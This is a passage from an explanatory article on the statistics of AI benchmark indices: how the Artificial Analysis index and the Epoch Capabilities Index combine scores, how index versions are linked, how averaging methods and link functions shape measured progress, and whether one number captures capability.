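| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 | 0.73 |

Two models had an old score of 62. A link through Astra gives them a predicted new score of 54, but they scored 50 and 48. Astra is the worst linking model in the table because its score fell the least. With a ratio link through DeepSeek V4 Pro, old scores of 62 and 20 become 42.1 and 13.6. With an additive link through the same model, they become 45 and 3.

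Fitting a straight line to all eight models helps, but the line fails for very low scores. The best fit is *new* = 1.26 × *old* − 28.4. For an old score of 62, it gives about 49.5, which is between the 50 and 48 that the two models got. It also gives about 24 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which scored 42 on version 4.1 and 26 on version 4.3. But for an old score of 20, it gives −3, which is impossible. The eight models all scored between 52 and 66 on the old version, so they provide little evidence about scores near 20.

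A model's new score can't be calculated exactly from its old score alone, because Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on the old version but differed by 6 points on the new one. Rounding can explain about one point of that difference. The order of some models also changed, with DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna on the old version and behind it on the new one.

The gap between Sol and Astra matters most for measuring progress, since Sol is Astra's predecessor. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, which reports the first results, describes the two as having "similar performance" on the index. Astra was 4 points ahead on version 4.2. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a 6-point lead on version 4.3. The measured gain from one OpenAI flagship to the next thus ranged from roughly zero to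 6 points within about a week, depending on the tests in the index.

Rerunning old models on the new benchmarks is better than linking the index's versions, and Artificial Analysis does this for many of them. Its current charts therefore don't show the break, which affects only people who combine scores published on different dates. But the new score is sometimes an estimate. Meta's original Muse Spark scored 52 in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), and its page now shows 31 with the note "Estimated". Rescoring also doesn't establish which version has the right slope. It makes the series consistent with the newest tests, on which the oldest models may all score close to the floor.

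### Arithmetic and geometric means

The index uses an arithmetic mean, which adds the scores. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root (for two scores, the square root of their product). The choice of mean can reverse a ranking, as in this made-up case.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Q | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

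Computer engineers argued about how to average benchmark results long before language models. *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) discusses the practice of dividing a computer's running times by those of a reference machine and averaging the ratios. Suppose machine X takes 2 seconds on one program and 80 on another, while machine Y takes 8 and 20. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 4 and 0.25. Their arithmetic mean is 2.125, so Y appears to take about twice as long as X. With Y as the reference, X's ratios are 0.25 and 4, so X appears to take about twice as long as Y.

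The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. The reference machine always cancels out, because the geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means. Fleming and Wallace proved that no other average has this property, provided that the average of identical numbers is that number and the order of the programs doesn't matter.

In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988), James Smith made what became the standard objection to the geometric mean. People care about how long they have to wait, and the geometric mean doesn't track that. Machine X needs 82 seconds to run both programs and machine Y needs 28, yet their geometric means are equal. Fleming and Wallace had themselves allowed adding the raw times when the total is meaningful.

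For AI benchmarks, the objection is stronger than the original argument. Percentages don't involve a reference machine, so there is nothing to cancel out. Their arithmetic mean is also meaningful, because it is the chance that the model succeeds if someone picks a benchmark at random according to the weights and then picks a random task from it.

The geometric mean has two problems of its own. A single score of 0% makes the whole average 0, so GPT-2 would score 0 on any index that included FrontierMath. The ranking can also depend on whether one averages success rates or failure rates. Model Q ranks higher on success rates, with a geometric mean of 45% to P's 30%. But P's failure rates are 10% and 90%, with a geometric mean of 30%, and Q's are both 55%, so P ranks higher on failure rates. The arithmetic mean and average log-odds each give the same order either way.

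### Tests from the theory of price indices

Statistical agencies have a similar problem with price indexes. A price index compares the cost of a basket of goods at two dates, but shops drop old products and bring in new ones. Economists have worked out tests that a good index should pass, many of which Irving Fisher collected in *The Making of Index Numbers* (1922). We can apply these tests here by treating each benchmark as a product and each model as a date.

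Several of the tests for price indices also work well for benchmark indices. The identity test requires an index to stay the same if no price changes. A series that joins version 4.1.1 directly to version 4.3 fails this test, because Astra's score fell 8 points even though Astra itself had not changed.

The time reversal test requires that converting a score from the old version of the index to the new one and back returns the original score. Ratio and additive links through a single model pass this test. The best-fitting line for the eight models fails if we fit a second line to convert new scores back into old ones. A gap of 10 points on the old version becomes 12.6 points on the new one, then 8.8 when converted back.

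Consistency under chaining, which Fisher called the circular test, is harder to achieve. It requires that linking version 1 to version 2 and then version 2 to version 3 give the same result as linking 1 to 3 directly. An additive link through Fable 5.1 turns an old score of 62 into 49 on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* now lists that model at 50, probably on version 5, so a second link through it turns the 49 into 46, and a direct link also gives 46. But Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* lists Meta's model at 37, down from 48, so using that model for the second link turns the 49 into 38. Chaining is consistent only as long as every link uses the same model, which can't continue indefinitely because developers eventually withdraw their old models.

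The units test also applies, under which a price index shouldn't depend on whether a shop sells flour by the kilogram or by the pound. The Artificial Analysis index similarly depends on the 2,000 in the formula for AA-Briefcase, unless the company adjusts the weight to compensate.

Other price index tests don't apply to benchmark averages. One requires the index to double if all prices double, but a score of 60% can't double. The factor reversal test requires a price index multiplied by a matching quantity index to equal the change in total spending, but nobody buys quantities of a benchmark. This lack of quantities matters a lot in practice because price statisticians can take their weights from household spending, whereas a benchmark average has no comparable source of weights unless its makers look at how people spend their working time, as the makers of the indexes for professions do.

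### Diverse tests make unstable rankings

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, 2024) examines a related weakness. It treats a multi-task benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Averaging scores corresponds to a cardinal system, in which voters grade the candidates, and averaging ranks corresponds to an ordinal system, in which voters only put them in order.

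Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to the ordinal kind. With three or more candidates, no voting rule that always yields a ranking can respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one voter all the power, and keep the order of two candidates independent of who else is running. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two models that come last on those two tasks but land between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's remain 2, 2 and 1, so B now leads with an average of 1.67 to A's 2, although neither model has changed.

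Cardinal systems have a similar problem with the scale of each task. In the example with P and Q, suppose a stricter grader halves every score on benchmark 1. P still beats Q there, 45% to 22.5%, but P's average falls to 27.5% and Q's to 33.75%, so Q now leads overall.

Zhang and Hardt measured how easily this happens on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. They measured diversity by how much the ranking of models differs between tasks. They measured sensitivity by how far the overall ranking moves after a change that should not matter, such as adding models or distorting one task's scores without reordering the models on that task. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to such changes.

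This trade-off is a problem for a broad index. If all nine components ranked the models identically, the weights wouldn't affect the order, but eight of the components would be redundant for ranking. When components disagree, the weights matter. For example, Astra was 19 points ahead of Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but about 45 Elo points behind on GDPval-AA, so its lead depends on the weight each one gets. The problem is much smaller for models several years apart, because nearly every test ranks them in the same order. However, Zhang and Hardt studied rankings, and the estimated pace of progress can be unstable even when the ranking is stable.

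Some of the disagreement between tasks may have little to do with capability. In the later paper *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The model rankings were then much more consistent across benchmarks. This suggests that models differ in how well their earlier training happened to prepare them for a particular test. The method requires training data for each benchmark and permission to train the models, so it helps little with the closed models at the top of the index.

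### The case for a plain average

The best argument for a plain average is that anyone can break it down by benchmark. Astra's 6-point lead over Sol on version 4.3 is a good example, because the company published most of the component results.

| Component | Astra's advantage over Sol | Weight | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, not making things up | 41 points | 5% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19 points | 10% | 1.9 |
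| AA-Briefcase | about 90 Elo | 15% | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 9 points | 5% | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 points | 10% | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 4 points | 10% | 0.4 |

These add up to 5.9 points, if the present conversion formula for AA-Briefcase already applied in September. The remaining components, including the loss on GDPval-AA, roughly cancel out. About a third of the lead comes from Astra declining to answer more often when it doesn't know. A reader who doesn't count that as capability can remove the component in a minute, without a statistical model, and get a lead of about 4 points.

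A plain average also never ranks a model below another that it matches or beats on every benchmark. Within one version of the index, adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. AA-Briefcase, the Elo component, would be an exception because its ratings shift as new models join the comparisons, so the company freezes each model's rating when that model enters the index.

Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language models, points out that the published rating can change after the index freezes it, while the official total still uses the frozen value. Outsiders who redo the sum may get a slightly different answer. They also can't check the component scores on private test sets, which are the hardest to game and made up 45% of the weight in version 4.3.

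The more serious limitation for long-run measurement is that a model needs a result on every component, and the components change every few months. On 2 November, 87 of the models in Raschka's gallery had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total for version 5.0. A series starting in 2022 or earlier needs a method that handles missing results, such as estimating each benchmark's difficulty from overlapping results.

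## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI gives every model a single score, even when the models have been tested on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues developed the method at Epoch AI with two co-authors from Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Epoch AI compares models to chess players and benchmarks to chess puzzles, which have ratings just as players do. A player who solves about half of the puzzles rated 2,000 is stronger than one who solves about half of those rated 1,500, even if the two have never seen the same puzzle.

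The statistics come from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. An "item" is normally a single question, but Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one item and use each model's average score on it, because question-by-question results aren't public for many benchmarks.

### One equation for every score

The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

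score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

*C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α_b* is the benchmark's slope, also called its discrimination. The link function σ turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. It is assumed to be the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

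Ho and colleagues started from the even simpler idea that scores rise linearly with capability until the benchmark becomes too easy. They used the S-curve to smooth the abrupt changes in slope. Benchmark scores also tend to follow an S-shape over time and as training compute grows.

The example below uses a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2. Ho and colleagues estimated the model capabilities, with o1 and GPT-5 at their high reasoning settings.

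| Model | Capability *C* | 2 × (*C* − 2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | −0.80 | 31% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 0.56 | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 1.30 | 79% |

The third column is the log-odds of success. On this benchmark, one more unit of capability always adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the same unit multiplies the odds by 2.7.

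A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but only over a narrow range. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the published index should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Rising from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. According to Ho and colleagues, the slope reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

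### Estimating everything at once

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together. They used 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup, and others from outside sources, where the setup varies.

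The procedure starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. An algorithm then adjusts them all to minimise the squared differences between expected and actual scores. It also adds a penalty on large values (L² regularisation with strength 0.1), which keeps estimates moderate where there is little data. The calculation takes a few seconds.

The index depends on models being tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. If one model were tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, their scores alone couldn't put them on a common scale. Results from a third model tested on both show how much harder the new benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

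Even with plenty of overlap, the scores can't determine the scale's unit or its zero. If we change the unit in the example by halving every capability and difficulty and doubling the slope, GPT-4 has a capability of 0.80 on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 4. The product is still 4 × (0.80 − 1) = −0.80, so the expected score is still 31%. The predictions for o1 and GPT-5 don't change either. The zero can also be moved, since adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves every gap the same.

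Fixing WinoGrande's slope at 1 and its difficulty at 0 sets the scale's unit and zero point, leaving 253 parameters to estimate. A model's capability is then the log-odds of its expected score on WinoGrande. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to an expected score of 83%, and GPT-5's capability of 2.65 corresponds to 93%.

### The published index

The public index fixes its scale with two models instead of a benchmark, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In the paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81. If that version is the anchor, one unit in the paper equals about 24 index points, which puts GPT-4 at about 125 and o1 at about 141. The zero is still arbitrary, so the index is at best an interval scale.

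The index has also grown, from 41 benchmarks in an earlier version of Epoch AI's *Overview* to the 59 now listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, with scores for 264 models. It excludes models released before 2023 because there is too little data on them. METR's time horizon is now one of the 59 benchmarks, so agreement between it and the index is no longer fully independent evidence.

Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects scores for guessing and for known errors in the benchmarks. It found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, the main set, so it treats a score of 40% there as 70%. If a model has several results on a benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the best one, which introduces the same upward bias as in record scores.

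The minimum of four benchmarks is also stricter than in the paper. Epoch AI now requires four scores between 10% and 90% after these corrections, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability. A comment on *A Benchmark Is a Sensor*, a post about a similar model, connects this with the item information curve, a standard tool of item response theory. The curve shows how precisely a question measures ability at each ability level, and it peaks where the test-taker has an even chance of success. In the paper's least-squares fit, a score of 95% has about 4% of the influence of a score of 50% on the same benchmark.

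The live index also expresses uncertainty better. Ho and colleagues drew their error bars by moving one estimate until the total error rose by 5%, which shows how sensitive the fit is to that estimate but not how likely a value is. The live version uses Bayesian statistics to produce a distribution of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI reports the mean and a 90% credible interval. The noise in scores can differ between benchmarks, and it shrinks as expected scores approach 0 or 100%.

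Epoch AI assigns the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on this scale, so those two scores have no uncertainty. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. The intervals also don't account for the possibility that the logistic equation is wrong.

### Half a unit a year

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65), or roughly 13 points on the published index by the conversion above.

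The equation reproduces the scores fairly well. Its average R², the share of the variation in scores that it explains, is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. This test is easy because the same scores were used to fit the equation. In a harder test, Ho and colleagues repeatedly held out a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. R² was 0.86, which is higher than the other figures probably because it pools all the benchmarks, and much of the variation in the pooled scores comes from some benchmarks being harder than others. The typical error was about 10 percentage points. On the example benchmark, an error of that size near the middle of the curve corresponds to 0.2 units, or more than four months of progress at the frontier. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the error.

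Some of the remaining error arises because models are better at some subjects than others, which a single number can't capture.

Ho and colleagues checked their results by changing one choice at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop randomly chosen benchmarks, 100 times | Median trend 0.54 a year (95% range 0.43 to 0.64) |
| Add data from before 2023 | Trend 0.42 a year (95% interval 0.37 to 0.46) |
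| Fix the scale with a different benchmark | Very small changes in capabilities |
| Require fewer benchmarks per model | Similar capabilities, more outliers |
| Compare benchmarks that AI developers report with others | Capabilities 0.12 units higher on the reported ones |
| Replace the S-curve with a clipped straight line | Similar accuracy |

The trend depends more on the period covered than on the choice of benchmarks. Adding the earlier data, only about 100 scores, lowers the trend by almost a quarter. Faster progress from 2024 on would explain this, but so could poor estimates for the early models.

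Comparing the benchmarks that developers report with those they don't was a test for gaming. If developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise, or publish only good results, models should look more capable on those benchmarks. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (the average p-value was 0.22). With only nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks, a modest amount of gaming could easily go undetected.

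The last check matters most for whether equal steps on the scale mean the same thing. Under the clipped line, a score rises in proportion to capability until it reaches 100%, then stays there. The clipped line had a slightly lower mean squared error than the S-curve (0.0095 versus 0.0098), but the S-curve did slightly better on the Akaike information criterion, another measure of fit, so the scores give little reason to prefer either curve. Ho and colleagues compared how well the two curves predict scores, which doesn't establish that they give the same pace of progress.

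### Why old scores move

A model's ECI can change even if nobody tests it again. Suppose GPT-4 had taken only the example benchmark and scored 31%. If newer models then did better on the benchmark than expected, its estimated difficulty might fall from 2.0 to 1.8. GPT-4's 31% would then imply a capability of 1.40 instead of 1.60. In practice a model has at least four scores, which limits the effect.

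This kind of revision is likely on new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest ones are probably too high. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat, so it is hard to tell from the scores how much better a model would have to be to reach 50%.

In their results, adding scores from before 2023 changed the estimates slightly. GPT-4 rose from 1.60 to 1.62 and GPT-5 fell from 2.65 to 2.61, which shrank the gap between the two models by 6%.

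The published index can also change because its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, must stay 20 points apart. If new results widened the estimated gap between them by 5% and changed nothing else, every other gap would shrink by about 5% in index points, and progress would appear slower throughout the series.

Sparse data can make the estimates much less stable. Models A, B and C from the first section scored 50%, 90% and 98% on the Easy benchmark and 1%, 5% and 35% on Hard. If we set Easy's slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0, and ignore the penalty on large values, both sets of capabilities below fit the scores closely.

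| | A | B | C | Expected on Easy | Expected on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0 | 2.20 | 3.89 | 50%, 90%, 98% | 0.3%, 5%, 35% |
| Second fit | 0 | 2.20 | 5.29 | 50%, 90%, 99.5% | 1%, 5%, 35% |

In the first fit, Hard has a slope of 1.37 and a difficulty of 4.34, and capability rises by 2.20 and then 1.69, so progress slows. In the second, Hard has a slope of 0.75 and a difficulty of 6.11, and capability rises by 2.20 and then 3.09, so progress speeds up. The first fit has a smaller sum of squared errors, but no prediction in the second is off by more than 1.5 points, and the standard error of a 98% score on a 100-question test is about 1.4 points. More benchmarks of intermediate difficulty would narrow the range of plausible fits, which is why the real index needs so many benchmarks.

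### Splitting a benchmark doubles its weight

Splitting a benchmark in two changes the ECI, although it should make no difference. The fit gives every score equal weight, whether it summarises 50 questions or 16,000. If a benchmark is split into two halves of similar difficulty, each model has two scores instead of one. As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, this is essentially the same as doubling the original benchmark's weight.

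For example, suppose a model's score on one benchmark implies a capability of 1.4 and its score on another implies 2.0. If both benchmarks are equally informative, the estimate is about 1.7. Splitting the second benchmark into halves raises the estimate to about 1.8. In the Bayesian version, the credible interval would also narrow, because the calculation treats the halves as separate evidence.

Benchmarks often come in related groups. The live index includes two sets of FrontierMath problems, two versions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld, a test of computer use. The benchmarks in each group differ in difficulty, but including them all gives some skills more weight. Epoch AI prevents one obvious case of double counting by using only the corrected score in the fit when a model has scores on both the old and the corrected version of a FrontierMath set.

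Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the equation to individual questions, as item response theory normally does. How the questions are grouped would then no longer matter. But results for individual questions are often missing, and large benchmarks would get more weight. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, would count 320 times as much as a benchmark with 50, unless someone chose weights to prevent it.

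### The curve sets the intervals

Lewis objects that the size of each step on the ECI comes largely from the link function, which the researchers chose. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve puts two models that score 27% and 50% one unit apart, but another curve would give a different distance.

The table below applies five curves to the expected scores from the first example (31% for GPT-4, 64% for o1 and 79% for GPT-5). All five rise steadily with capability. Two are asymmetric; one approaches 100% faster than it leaves 0%, and the other does the reverse.

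| Link function | Size of first step compared with second |
|---|---|
| Asymmetric, slow approach to 100% | 1.5 times |
| Logistic | 1.8 times |
| Normal (the bell curve's cumulative form) | 1.9 times |
| Clipped straight line | 2.2 times |
| Asymmetric, fast approach to 100% | 2.4 times |

The step from GPT-4 to o1 is the larger one under all five curves, but it took 21 months, while the second step took less than 8. Progress per month therefore rose by about 80% under the first curve and by about 15% under the last, even though the scores were the same.

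The difference should be smaller in a fit to many benchmarks. A range of capability near the top of one benchmark's curve is near the bottom of another's, so an asymmetry that stretches the steps on one compresses them on the other. But this only helps if the benchmarks overlap well, and the fit still assumes that they all follow the same curve, differing only in position and steepness.

Lewis doubts that they do, and one reason they might not is that a benchmark's questions can fall into easy and hard groups. Suppose half the questions are easy (difficulty 1) and half are hard (difficulty 3), each with a slope of 4. GPT-4 gets nearly all the easy ones right and almost none of the hard ones. The expected scores for GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 are 46%, 52% and 60%. The second gain is larger than the first, even though the capabilities are the same as before. The benchmark's curve has a flat stretch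 in the middle that no single logistic curve has. Someone who fitted a logistic curve to these scores alone would conclude that the second step in capability was larger.

If every benchmark can have its own rising curve, the scores no longer determine the intervals on the capability scale. One can stretch or squeeze any part of the scale without changing the order, then bend each benchmark's curve to compensate, and all the expected scores stay the same. Mokken scaling, a branch of item response theory, has a similar limitation. It assumes little more than that better test-takers do better on every item, so it orders the test-takers but doesn't measure the distances between them.

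If new benchmarks are steeper, meaning that the same gain in capability raises scores more, scores can still rise quickly even when models improve more slowly. The ECI's fit can separate a change in the models from a change in the benchmarks, but only because it assumes that the same kind of curve relates capability to score on every benchmark.

Lewis concedes that changing the curve would mostly affect fine detail, such as the size of the step between two neighbouring releases, and would leave the broad pattern unchanged. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its own ranking, in which the weakest model gets 1, the next 2, and so on, so a chart that ignored the intervals between scores and plotted only the ranks would look similar.

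A correlation this high can occur even when progress is steady on one scale and accelerates strongly on the other. For example, the numbers from 1 to 200 also correlate at 0.97 with their squares, although the gaps between successive squares grow from 3 to 399. The correlation supports the claim that models have improved a great deal since 2023, but not a claim about the exact shape of the curve.

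### What equal slopes would buy

A simpler version of the equation has better-founded intervals. In the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, every item has the same slope. With that slope set to 1, the chance that a test-taker with ability *C* answers a question of difficulty *D* correctly is

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(*D* − *C*)).

The Elo formula for the chance that player A beats player B, whose ratings are *R_A* and *R_B*, is

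*P* = 1/(1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*)/400)).

The Rasch and Elo formulas are the same equation in different units, with a correct answer corresponding to a win. Because 10 equals *e*^2.303, one Rasch unit equals about 173.7 Elo points, and dividing Elo ratings by that number turns the Elo formula into the Rasch formula.

If all benchmarks have the same slope, a given gap in ability between two models multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. With a slope of 2, for example, GPT-5's odds of success would be about 8 times GPT-4's, whether the benchmark was easy or hard. Psychometricians call this property specific objectivity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, gives it as one reason for the Rasch model's special status. Another is that the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability, provided that every AI model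 was given the same questions.

Unlike in the Rasch model, the same gain in ECI score can multiply a model's odds of success by different factors on different benchmarks. By Epoch AI's estimates of the slopes, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. Which benchmark is easier can also depend on a model's score, which can't happen under the Rasch model. Models with a score of 140 should do better on WeirdML, but those with a score of 150 should do better on ARC-AGI.

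AI researchers can check such conditions more directly than school testers can. They can observe a language model's chance of success by giving it the same question hundreds of times, since it doesn't remember earlier attempts as a pupil would. The Stanford chapter connects this with additive conjoint measurement, a theory of when the order of results is enough to support a scale with meaningful intervals. It also lists caveats, including sampling error, skills that vary along more than one dimension, and freedom in the choice of link function.

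Building a Rasch version of the ECI would require finding or designing benchmarks with nearly equal slopes and discarding much of the existing data. Equal steps on the resulting scale would have a clear meaning, because each would multiply the odds of answering a benchmark question correctly by the same factor. Lewis points out that this still wouldn't be a scale of capability in general, any more than a percentage score is.

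### The same problem in schools

Schools have long faced a similar problem in measuring how much children learn over several years. A test that suits eight-year-olds is too easy for fourteen-year-olds, so testers have to put different tests on one scale, which they call vertical scaling. They usually rely on questions or pupils shared between the tests for neighbouring year groups, much as the ECI relies on models evaluated on both old and new benchmarks.

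The choice of method can compress or stretch growth at the upper end of the scale, so children can seem to learn either less or more each year as they get older. If the scores of 31%, 64% and 79% belonged to pupils tested at ages eight, ten and twelve, growth over the first two years would be 1.5 or 2.4 times growth over the next two, depending on the curve. It is hard to tell from the scores alone which curve is right.

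School testers also have much better data. They may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, and they can decide in advance which pupils answer which questions. The ECI has 59 items and 264 models, and most of the models have been tested on only a minority of the items. Researchers could close some of this gap by running more old models on new benchmarks, while those models remain available, and more new models on old benchmarks. That would make the estimates of slopes and difficulties more precise, but it wouldn't show which link function is right.

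### The case for reading the scale as linear

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. It also says that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. Other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points, according to the *FAQ*. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

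The ECI makes several relationships simple, and scales that do this are often useful. Within any one benchmark, equal increases in ECI multiply the expected odds of success by the same factor. Frontier scores also rise roughly linearly over time, and scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, although the fit uses neither release dates nor compute.

The straight line over time can't be used both as evidence that the scale is right and as a finding that progress is steady. On a scale that stretched the upper end, the same models' scores would curve upward. The relationship with compute is better evidence for the scale because it doesn't involve time, but whether that relationship is a straight line also depends partly on the initial choice of scale.

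A more direct test of the index is to compare it with people's impressions of successive models. In the fit that includes the early data, an early version of GPT-3 has a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 has 1.62, and GPT-5 has 2.61. The second jump is about 1.6 times the first, yet Ho and colleagues note that many people found it less impressive. They suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3, may have made GPT-5 seem less of an advance, or that the sparse data on early models may have produced a poor estimate.

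Both explanations are plausible. A third is that the size of a jump on the scale doesn't reflect how impressive it is. Taking logarithms of the three capabilities preserves their order but makes the two jumps nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.48.

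## Whether one number can describe a model's capability

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe capability, but they chose a single score because it is simple. A single score loses little information if the models that are best at mathematics are also best at coding, vision and everything else. But if models have different strengths, the score hides them, and the measured pace of progress depends on which subjects the benchmarks cover.

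### Correlations and components

The table below shows made-up correlations between scores on four benchmarks for the same set of models. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
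| Coding | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Computer use | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, so a model that beats the average on one benchmark tends to beat it on the others. Principal component analysis measures how strong this tendency is. It rescales every benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component. Here the weights are 0.5 on each benchmark. The sum has a variance of 3, and the four benchmarks have a total variance of 4, so the first component explains 75% of the variance. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, no component would explain more than 25%.

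The second component explains as much as possible of what is left, here 15%. Its weights are 0.5 on coding and computer use and −0.5 on science and mathematics. A model that is one standard deviation above average in science and mathematics but average in the other two scores 1 on the first component, and so does a model with the opposite strengths. On the second component, they score −1 and 1 respectively.

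Even random numbers produce some components that are larger than others, so researchers need a rule for deciding which to keep. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a component only if it is larger than 95% of its counterparts in random data of the same shape. Factor analysis is a related method that sets aside the variation specific to each benchmark and describes only the variation that benchmarks share.

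### One large component

In analyses of real scores, one component is usually much larger than the rest. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied 77 open models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

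Studies of later models found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found that the first component accounts for 79% across twelve benchmarks and 96 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting). Both studies used scores from Artificial Analysis, so their results aren't fully independent.

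Other researchers have found three or eight factors. Zhu points out that the number of factors depends on the rule used to choose it as well as on the data. Parallel analysis gave one factor for Zhu's data, while another standard criterion gave four.

The size of the first component also depends on how far apart the models' release dates are. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of dates raises such figures, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Suppose that each of the four benchmarks in the example correlates at 0.7 with release date. Removing the effect of date lowers the correlations between benchmarks from 0.8 and 0.6 to about 0.61 and 0.22. The first component's share of the variance then falls from 75% to 51%, and the second's rises from 15% to 29%.

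When Zhu made this correction to the real scores, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate of this fall is very imprecise, and its 95% interval includes zero. The correction also removes real progress, since newer models are better. The corrected figure therefore describes how models of the same age differ, while the uncorrected one is more relevant to a trend over many years. A single number is better suited to showing that AI has improved since 2023 than to comparing two models released in the same month.

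### Claudiness

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the data behind the ECI for anything beyond general capability. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it filled in missing scores from the five most similar models. The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive. The second was only borderline significant under parallel analysis. These benchmarks had the largest weights in it:

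| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

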